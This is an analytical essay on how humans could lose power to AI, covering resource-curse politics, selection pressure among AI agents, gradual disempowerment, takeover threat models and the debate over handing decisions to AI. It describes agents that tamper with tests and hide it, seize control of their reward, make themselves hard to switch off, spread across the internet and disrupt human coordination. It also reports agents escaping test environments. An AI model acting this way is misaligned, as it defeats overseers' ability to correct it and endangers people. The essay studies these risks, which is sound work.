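*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison and lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine quote at length, contrast Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then spent decades under a single autocrat, and their resource revenues were slightly more than $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

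Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by whether rulers fear a revolt. Those who fear one placate the population with clinics and schools, while those who feel safe share the money with a small circle. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970, during a rebellion in the south of the country.

This suggests that Omanis got their hospitals partly because they threatened the government, which should worry anyone who hopes that AI revenue will pay for a generous welfare state. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap drones to remove that danger, and they doubt that a government would keep up benefits it had granted only under threat. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Such states rule through fear, which doesn't work on software agents, and they would also face growing numbers of redundant and resentful citizens.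 Much depends on whether the government's own machines stay obedient, because if they do, resentful citizens are much less of a threat than the Omani rebels were.

Established democracies have a better precedent. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this decline. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press, long before it discovered oil. By 2025 its oil fund held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant.

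Some political scientists doubt that oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that earlier studies mostly compared oil producers with other countries, and so could not rule out other causes of the producers' autocracy. They instead tracked individual countries over time, some from the nineteenth century onwards. Greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make these countries more dictatorial in the long run and, if anything, went with slightly more democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did help autocrats stay in power, but only after the 1970s, once governments had captured profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

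If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on which governments collect the money from AI. Governments that host the leading AI companies could come to resemble modern oil states. Most countries host none and would be more like the oil producers of the 1950s, with the profits going abroad. Their citizens might keep some influence over their governments, but those governments would have little to give them.

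### Selection among machines

A conscientious government or owner might resist a bad incentive, but selection is harder to resist because it can change an economy without changing anyone's mind. If companies that keep people in charge grow more slowly than fully automated ones, the automated companies will gradually make up more and more of the economy.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines that the most competitive emulations stop doing their own arithmetic and buy it from a specialist module, then do the same with language and finally with decisions about their own lives. Those that prefer to do things for themselves lose ground, leaving a world of unconscious modules. In another version, the workers remain conscious, but friendship, jokes and dancing disappear because constant drudgery pays better. Bostrom argues that humans have a taste for play and company because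 it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and that there is no guarantee it always will.

He also thinks that human biology has given people a false sense of security about population growth. Incomes rose over the past two centuries because economies grew faster than populations, whose growth was limited by slow human reproduction and by many couples wanting few children. Copies of software don't need to grow up before they can be copied again, so their numbers could rise much faster. A thousand copies doubling every week would number about a billion after twenty weeks, and a welfare system that promised each one an income would go bankrupt.

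Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, applies evolutionary reasoning to designed AI. He uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, none of which mentions genes:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

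AI systems meet these conditions easily. Companies train different models and give them different instructions. Developers reuse code, data and designs from earlier versions. Customers drop the models they find less useful, and competitors imitate the ones that sell.

George Price's equation, which Hendrycks cites, gives the size of the effect. If each variant passes on its trait unchanged, then over one generation

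change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI agents follow the rule "never break the law" and the other half follow "don't get caught". Give the law-abiding agents a z of 0 and one copy each, and the others a z of 1 and 1.2 copies. The covariance is 0.05 and the average number of copies is 1.1, so the share of agents willing to break the law rises by about 4.5 percentage points, from 50% to 54.5%. After ten generations it is 86%.

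Hendrycks expects the laxer rule to win in this way because an agent that can break the law has all the options of one that cannot, and a few more. He calls such agents "selfish", meaning only that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Appearing useful can help an agent spread as much as being useful does. An agent can also spread by becoming hard to switch off, for instance by being tied into a company's payroll and accounts.

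However, Lewontin's conditions imply only that whatever spreads faster will become more common, not that the winners will be selfish. Dog breeding met all three conditions and produced animals that are mostly friendly to people, and the buyers of AI might likewise choose honest and obedient systems. Hendrycks answers that people can reward only what they notice, so an AI that knows more than its users can do well by telling them what they expect to hear.

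The same problem limits what the law can do. If a crime earns a company $1 million and regulators detect one crime in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 million to make the crime unprofitable. If the company's agents learn to hide crimes so well that regulators catch only one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $100 million.

### How long selection would take

How quickly one type of firm displaces another depends on their growth rates. Suppose one type has a share p of the economy and grows at a rate g, while its rivals grow at a rate r. Each year multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by (1 + g)/(1 + r). Going from 1% to 99% of the total means going from odds of 1/99 to odds of 99, a factor of 9,801, so the number of years it takes is

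t = ln 9,801 / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + r)]

| Growth of the faster type | Growth of its rivals | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 100% | 90% | 90 | 179 |
| 12% | 10% | 255 | 510 |

With annual growth rates of 12% and 10%, selection is too slow to be much of a threat by itself. Laws and tastes would change many times in the 510 years the shift would take, and an economy growing at 10% a year would run out of resources before then, since it would have to become about 10²¹ times larger. With rates of 100% and 50%, the economy could go from being run almost entirely by people to almost entirely by machines within one person's career. Imitation could speed this up, since a firm can copy a rival's methods before the rival outgrows it.

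Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. In the 32-year case, the slower firms end up with 1% of the total but are about 430,000 times larger than when they started. Their owners could be extremely rich in anything machines can make more of, but still be outbid for things in fixed supply, such as land. Bostrom also doubts that much more powerful neighbours would respect the owners' property for ever.

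### Could aligned machines protect people?

Good AI might give citizens more power than they have now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could manage their affairs better and so increase their effective control. For example, a tenant with an AI lawyer would be harder to cheat, and voters could ask an AI adviser whether a proposed reform would leave them powerless.

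Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks that people would lose out even if every AI were faithful to its user and its developer. They would voluntarily hand over more and more power, in a vicious circle, until AIs controlled the future and most of its resources. A commenter on the piece thinks this would not happen if everyone had an AI that represented their interests, accepted correction and looked after their assets, but suspects that Kulveit and colleagues think it would.

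How much a faithful AI could help people probably depends on what they have left to bargain with. Even a brilliant negotiator can win little for workers whose employer no longer needs them. A faithful AI would do far more for someone who has shares, land or a vote that still counts than for someone who has only labour to offer.

Owners are therefore in a much stronger position. They can tell a machine-run company to grow as fast as any rival, keep them fed, and hand over the proceeds when asked. Feeding people would cost very little compared with the size of a huge machine economy. If it used up 0.01% of the company's assets each year, and both the company and an ownerless rival otherwise doubled in size annually, the rival would need about 92,000 years to go from 1% of their combined assets to 99%.

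Supervision could cost far more than food. If waiting for human approval cut a company's growth from 100% to 50% a year, its ownerless rivals would again need only 32 years. So owners would have to stay in charge without slowing the company down. That might be hard, because on Chin and colleagues' account of control, an owner has to keep track of what is happening, decide what to do about it, be able to intervene, and keep choosing new goals as circumstances change. If the owner stops paying attention and no longer understands those circumstances, even a perfectly obedient company will be carrying out old orders.

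If owners did manage it, the result might be rule by a few people. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks these pressures are more likely to concentrate power in some humans, or in misaligned AIs, than to disempower everybody. Humans would still run the world if a few of them held power, but a former bookkeeper with no shares would have no say in either case. Giving everyone shares might help, but the companies that come to matter may not be on the stock market yet, and shares are worth something only while courts and governments enforce the claims of people they no longer need.

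### Could law or resistance stop it?

Governments can change which firms grow fastest. Bostrom suggests taxing the kinds of activity that threaten to crowd out worthwhile lives and subsidising those lives, instead of banning anything. If firms reinvest everything they earn, a tax of half the yearly gains would slow firms growing at 100% to the 50% growth of their rivals. If the two rates were 12% and 10%, a tax of one sixth of the faster firms' gains would be enough.

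Such a tax works within one country, but it slows that country down in its competition with others. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could reliably control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. Drago and Laine are extremely wary of letting any one actor dominate the world, because nobody could do anything if that actor turned out to be corrupt.

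Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government could stop competition from pushing the world where almost nobody wants it to go, but that strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defenders, could in principle do so too. If a country needed few resources to defend its territory against a much larger neighbour, it could grow slowly and keep people in charge. It might survive even after falling far behind.

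The outcome also depends on how much decency puts an actor at a disadvantage. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete starts from the worry that giving up some goodness for power, whenever the chance arises, makes an actor more likely to win. Carlsmith warns that this is very abstract, and it plainly does not hold in every case. Honest firms find lenders and partners more easily, and over the past two centuries free and well-educated countries have often been the strongest. Drago and Laine agree that competitiveness and human welfare have gone together in modern times, but they fear that AI will end that connection.

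People might also refuse to go along. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Both include feedback that speeds the decline but omit feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, new parties and shifts in public mood. He expects serious conflict even before very advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they think is coming, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail.

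Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but people can resist it best while they still have something to withhold. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that societies can deal with these problems as they emerge, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might be irreversible by the time anyone saw it. That is plausible for a visible problem such as unemployment, but less so for a loss of bargaining power, which weakens the people who would have to respond. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore argues that legislatures should start taxing AI use now, while governments still depend on their citizens' earnings.

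## Machines seizing control, and whether they would keep humans alive

People could also lose power quickly, if AI systems seized it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, that there is a high risk of such a takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals "call[ing] the shots" on Earth as humans do now. Even a president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This would be control succession by force, whether or not anyone died.

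### How a takeover could come about

AI companies want AI to do the work their researchers now do. If they succeed, each model will help build the next one faster, much as I. J. Good predicted in 1965. Christiano's main evidence is mathematics, where he thinks AI brought more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks machine learning could make similar gains. It is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but it attracts far more money and attention.

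Christiano now puts the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating at about two-thirds, up from one half two months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Part of his evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Christiano thinks their findings fit a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress over six to twelve months. He has low confidence in the numbers, and outsiders cannot check them properly because most of the data remain private.

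Faster research would be less alarming if companies could reliably give AI the goals they intend. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. In the version Christiano helped invent, the scores come from people's ratings of the system's answers. Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software and scores it by whether the program passes a set of tests. The agent can score well by repairing the program or by tampering with the tests. The grader can penalise only the tampering it detects, so the penalty may teach the agent to hide it better. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton making the point that a system can give answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

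An agent trained in this way may end up pursuing high scores, a goal that nobody chose for its own sake. It can have a goal in this sense without having feelings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the chess engine Stockfish plays tenaciously for every pawn without caring about pawns. He expects similar tenacity from any AI that can solve very hard problems, because an AI that gives up easily can't solve them, and its developer would replace it with one that can.

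Power helps with almost any goal. Humans evolved with no particular interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous mines because metal is useful for many other things. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give this example in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For an agent that pursues high scores, the most useful power is control over the scoring. In *The loss of control of AI* (2026), Michael Cohen argues that agents trained to maximise long-term reward have an incentive to take complete control of that reward if they can confidently do so, which requires blocking human control. Cohen also describes safer designs, such as agents that imitate people or ignore the long term. These designs seem to make the systems less capable, which puts a careful company at a disadvantage.

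Christiano imagines such an agent coming to treat people as its main obstacle. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) relays a scenario in which it takes control of one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, with each gain making the next one easier. To shut it down, people would have to agree to act while their rivals still relied on AI, and the AI could disrupt their coordination.

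The step from cheating on a test to ruling the world is the most doubtful part of this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* lists several reasons the agent might never get that far, though Mowshowitz largely shares Christiano's fears. The agent might get its high score and want nothing more, it might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. An agent that was unsure of winning could also do better by obeying the law and making deals. But Mowshowitz also gives a reason for the agent to continue, which is that its high score isn't safe as long as people can retake control of the scoring system.

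In several tests during 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and interfered with real computer systems. This is good evidence that training can produce agents that pursue high scores against their developers' wishes, and that developers can fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence about whether such agents would seek power over people, and almost no evidence about whether they could defeat a government that fought back. Christiano thinks the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except mainly that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he calls the harm from such incidents "very small-scale".

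Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that there is little evidence the agents were acting of their own volition. That may be right, but Christiano's argument doesn't require machines to have volition, just as the chess engine Stockfish doesn't need it to win.

### How likely it is

Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to go slower and hopes the real probability is much lower, but he considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic government policies. He warns that no model or track record supports any particular number, so every estimate is a subjective opinion. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

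His earlier estimates help show what has changed. Infobae repeats his figures from September 2026, and Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) quotes older ones from a podcast.

| Date | What Christiano was estimating | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Takeover in which many or most people die | 10–20% |
| 2023 | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level | up to about 50% |
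| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | Takeover within one year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Takeover if people build AI as fast as they can | about 50% |

These estimates are for slightly different events, but he seems to have changed his mind less about how dangerous very capable AI would be than about how soon it will arrive. He told Patel that his most obvious mistake in past predictions was expecting slower progress.

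Other people who expect rapid progress see almost no danger. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host who spent almost twenty years in investment banking and private equity, expects AI to be improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". As Shapira summarises his reasoning in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, no single AI can take control of the future because many AIs will compete with one another and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

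Zero is too confident a forecast for a technology that changes this quickly. The economist Noah Smith's 0.1%, from an earlier debate with Shapira, leaves some room for error. But Narayanan's reason should be taken seriously, because an AI that tried to seize power would have to deal with the AIs of governments, banks and rival companies. Those AIs would protect people only if enough of them stayed loyal to people. European empires competed for centuries, and their rivalry did little to protect the people they colonised.

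Narayanan puts the chance of doom at zero, but he still gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded in favour of silicon. He does not count this form of succession as doom.

### What it would cost to spare humanity

Machines that had taken over would still have to do something about the humans. Some optimists argue that they would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth does use very little of it. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R on a sphere whose radius is the distance d between them, so its share of the Sun's light is

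πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / [4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

with both lengths in metres. That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of their energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion.

Keeping people alive would take even less energy than lighting the whole planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take much more sunlight than that, but still only a small part of what the planet gets.

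The larger loss is probably delay. Industry that grew as fast as possible could overheat the Earth or strip it of living things, so machines that wanted to keep it habitable would have to expand more slowly. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that this would delay them by closer to a month than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources in total to spare humans. A month is a long time in a race, but less than a ten-billionth of a billion years, and a civilisation spreading between galaxies might last much longer than a billion years.

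### Whether machines would pay

Christiano argues that keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for their survival could be enough. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife they will never see, or on honouring gods they doubt exist. An AI that had learned from people might well end up with some slight concern for them among many other preferences. It might also spare them as part of a trade, for example by keeping them alive in case it later met a civilisation that would give it something in exchange for them.

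Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would still need a reason to keep humans alive, even if doing so took few of its resources. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they point out that most people do not give the nearest anthill the tiny amount of sugar that would keep it well fed. A superintelligence would spend 800 gigawatts on humans only if it preferred this to every other use of that power.

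Humans could not count on trade with the machines to keep them alive either. Yudkowsky notes that the argument from comparative advantage depends on both sides continuing to exist. If the weaker side's land and sunlight are worth more to the stronger side than anything the weaker side can sell, the stronger side may do better to take them, as Europeans took Native Americans' land. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so the first might be safer getting rid of them. Another commenter on his essay replies that this would be unnecessary, because assigning several superintelligent police officers to every human would also take almost none of the machines' resources.

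Yudkowsky and Soares are right that machines would not spare Earth just because space is large. Their reply is less effective against Christiano, who thinks an AI is unlikely to be completely indifferent to humans. Yudkowsky argues that even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money long before paying for most of the things he could possibly buy. This argument would succeed if an AI's preferences were a random sample of all possible preferences. But companies train AI on human writing and human approval, so its preferences are much more likely to involve humans than, say, any particular anthill.

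An AI with preferences about humans might still want to change them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might keep a version of humanity edited to suit its taste, much as a conservationist might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature.

Ryan Greenblatt estimates the death toll in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, assuming that AIs have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail to save them, perhaps because the AIs were impatient or never got around to it. Together, these figures give about a 70% chance that a slight motive would exist and be enough. After allowing for stronger concern, for AIs that want to harm people, and for deaths during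 the takeover itself, he puts the chance of human extinction at 25% and expects about half of the people now living to die.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort, and his estimates are very sensitive to the first number. A commenter finds the reasoning sensible but gives no more than a 10% to 15% chance that AIs would care even a little. Greenblatt's estimates can still help interpret other forecasts. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. If AI could kill everyone only through a takeover, and one in four takeovers ended in extinction, Hubinger's figure would imply a chance of takeover above 40%. If extinction were almost certain after a takeover, a chance of takeover only slightly above 10% would be enough to produce the same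 10% risk.

Machines that cared about people might still kill them if they were at war with one another. Christiano considers this the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Growing a few days faster makes almost no difference to an AI with no rivals, but in a war it could decide who wins. This complicates Narayanan's case. Competition between AIs might make a takeover less likely, but if they took over anyway and kept fighting, sparing humans could put them at a much greater disadvantage. An AI barely strong enough to seize power might also kill large numbers of people because it had no other way to be sure of keeping power.

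### Reserves, pets and side effects

If machines did keep people alive because it took few resources, they might choose the way that took the fewest. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping human bodies alive, which would take more than keeping people only as uploads. A machine with a very slight concern for humans might therefore boil the oceans but leave the survivors in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them on a computer. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person would not have agreed to it after thinking it over.

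More generous machines might give humans a reserve. This could be the whole Earth or what Soares, who does not rule out such outcomes, calls a "spare asteroid-turned-computer". People there could hold elections, run schools and set local taxes. They might live better than many people do now, but they could not expand, and they could not defend the reserve if the machines found another use for it.

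Humans could also live as pets, much as Samuel Butler imagined. But Butler's machines needed people. Machines that didn't would keep humans only if they enjoyed their company or found some other use for them. *living with agi how to avoid extinction* imagines people surviving "only as tightly managed pets or biological insurance", and its discussion suggests that their keepers might stop them from having children or engineer them to be happy. Humans have also changed their own pets, breeding some dogs to have faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, mostly because people liked how they looked.

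Being useful to a machine would give the people now alive little protection. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that even if a machine wanted something humans produce, it could get more of it from domesticated humans that took fewer resources to feed. A machine would have reason to keep people free and flourishing only if it valued this for its own sake.

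Finally, humans could die out as a side effect of industry. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this could happen without anyone planning to kill humanity. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and come to outnumber human voters, so people lose power without machines seizing it. Then solar panels become more profitable than farms. This is economically plausible because a solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, while a wheat field turns well under a hundredth into food. As fields disappear, fewer people can afford to eat, and in some regions pollution that does not affect machines poisons the people who remain. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of the others starve within a few years after the world gives up farming.

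## Deliberately handing decisions to machines

People might give machines power without the machines having to seize it, most likely because the machines did the job better. People can choose to do this one step at a time, and the early steps are often sensible.

### From carrying out orders to keeping control

A river authority that runs a chain of dams could hand its decisions to software in stages. At first its engineers decide how much water to release, and software opens the gates. Later the software recommends the releases and the engineers approve them. Then the authority lets the software choose the goals, including how much flood risk the towns downstream should bear so that farmers can irrigate and power stations can run. Finally the authority gives up its right to take the job back. It might have a respectable reason, such as stopping politicians from ordering extra water for farmers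 before elections.

The engineers could end up following every recommendation the software makes without being lazy or gullible. Suppose they answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, the software does so 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 9.9% of cases the software is right and the engineers are wrong, and in 0.9% the reverse is true. An engineer who overrules the software whenever she disagrees with it will be wrong in eleven out of twelve of those disagreements. She would make fewer mistakes by approving every recommendation, but then nobody would catch the software's errors in the 0.9% of cases where she would have been right.

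The authority can legally take back control until it gives up the right to do so, but this becomes impractical much earlier, within some years of the engineers' last refusal to sign. It would need people who can run the dams themselves and tell when something is wrong. If it stops replacing idle engineers and 10% leave each year, half will be gone in less than seven years, and the rest will not have made a hard decision in all that time. Once the software also chooses the goals, the engineers can no longer complain that it is failing to do what they asked. They would still notice a flood, but perhaps not a slow shift of water from one group of farmers to another.

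An authority that foresaw this could keep its engineers in practice, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand in simulators. The practice costs money every year, and its benefit is invisible until something goes wrong.

### Dean Ball's "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI policy, thinks much of the AI industry already expects to hand over far more than dams. He gave a lecture on the subject at Harvard on 22 October 2026 and adapted it into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published in November. The essay opens with a note that the views are his own and not necessarily those of OpenAI or its other employees.

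Ball writes that the technology industry has plenty of hopeful visions of technology, such as flying cars and nuclear fusion, but no hopeful vision of institutions. He illustrates the vision he finds most common, which people whisper or leave unsaid, with a company that can do almost everything without human labour, including research, negotiating contracts and allocating capital. It does this work better than rivals whose human staff use AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". Competition could then spread the change through the world economy, much as in gradual disempowerment, until humans had given up their primacy over commerce.

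Ball does not claim to know what would follow. Machines that cared about humans might make them rich, humans might become irrelevant, or a few people might hold extraordinary power over everyone else. In each case humans would no longer have primacy in the world, an outcome he thinks his industry has silently accepted. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that the industry had accepted it "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

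Ball's claim of a mostly unspoken consensus is hard to check, though his job gives him more chances than most people to hear it. Several prominent people in the industry have since rejected a handover, but that does not refute him, because he described what his colleagues expect, not what they want. Some of them do seem to feel carried along. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as "roon", who says that a handover is easy to oppose in principle. In practice, roon says, betting on machines has been the best predictor of success for decades, and organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the effort. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own.

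Ball denies that the outcome is inevitable. He said that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the silent consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than there is. This is a fair criticism of their timing, but it is less reassuring about his imaginary company, which no longer needs the human supervision under which AI has mostly worked so far. The Harvard Crimson reports that Ball admitted he could be wrong. If autonomous companies began to beat human ones, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

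According to The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine that reviewed the lecture, Ball argues that humans are morally entitled to go on directing society and civilisation because they built both. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation, but it remains a "human conversation". He calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

People who build something usually have a claim to it, which is a good objection to giving it away without asking them. But it is less clear that their claim holds forever against newcomers. Immigrants' children did not build the country they were born in, yet in most democracies they can grow up to vote like everyone else. If machines turned out to be moral patients, Ball would need another reason to treat them differently.

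The Salient also describes Ball's remedies, in a hostile tone. People would stop building the kinds of AI that could cause serious trouble and set clearer limits on data use and on what AI systems can do. Governments might have to restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few, or even nationalise the industry. Ball prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation, because he fears that regulation would drive dangerous development underground, as the war on drugs did to the drug trade.

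These remedies fit badly with the principles Ball set out in August 2026 in OpenAI's *introducing ai futures*. He wrote that human institutions should keep primacy in directing world affairs, but also that collective action against AI's risks should be as narrow and modest as possible, and that law should avoid centralising power. The Crimson's report suggests that he meant the illiberal measures only for an emergency in which autonomous companies were already winning. If so, the Salient has wrongly presented them as his general programme.

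Ball's more hopeful suggestion is that people use AI to ask bolder questions and become "a man expanded". The Salient objects that he leaves out virtue. Knowing more will not make anyone care about human freedom, and if governments restrict knowledge about AI to a few companies, that knowledge will go to the executives who, according to Ball, have accepted the silent consensus. This is a serious problem for any remedy that relies on a trusted few. The magazine also argues that humanity needs a better defence than simply being human, and that AI should help people become good as well as free. But people's right to govern themselves has never depended on their virtue, and a government that trained its citizens in virtue would first have to decide for them what virtue is.

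### The argument over Anthropic

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the sources described a consensus among some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that Anthropic disputed this, with a spokesperson saying that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

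Amodei himself called the claim absurd and described turning over governance to AI as "a terrible idea". Since ancient times, defenders of autocracy have promised that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts that it does, but he would not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it did, and he thinks this reasoning "applies word for word against governance by AI".

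He also distinguishes governing people from automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He often favours automating tasks, but with limits. For example, he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision, and he warns that people may not be able to trust AI's work on alignment.

Each side accuses the other of marketing. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" in the Axios story are mostly people at OpenAI. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei complained of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" by companies that praise human agency while releasing ever more capable automation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Real Americans On AI*, Scott Alexander jokes that companies that want AI to take every job are calling companies that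 want AI to run the government "handoverists".

Apart from the unnamed sources, the main evidence against Anthropic is a slide from several years ago that came to light in a lawsuit and is quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. On it, Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, asked what Anthropic's vision for a better world was and added in brackets "utopia ruled by god in a box". The bracketed phrase shows that the idea was around at Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of what the company plans now.

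Obsolete makes the better objection that nobody voted to build machines meant to replace human labour. Amodei said in February 2026 that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values, but that legislatures were too slow for this today. In September he told CBS that joint oversight by democratic governments would take years of work. Yet he thinks AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2027. If legitimacy matters more than speed when machines might govern, it should also matter when a company decides whether to build them.

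A few days before the Axios story, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He added that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path. Common Dreams reported a reply from Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who said that Wang had not hinted at what the alternative was or said that Meta would slow down. Fithian proposes stopping the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiating a deal with China to make the halt international.

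Two well-known safety researchers also oppose a handover, according to Mowshowitz. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, disavows what Ball calls the silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, believes humans should keep control and has an idea of how they might do it.

### Is there another plan?

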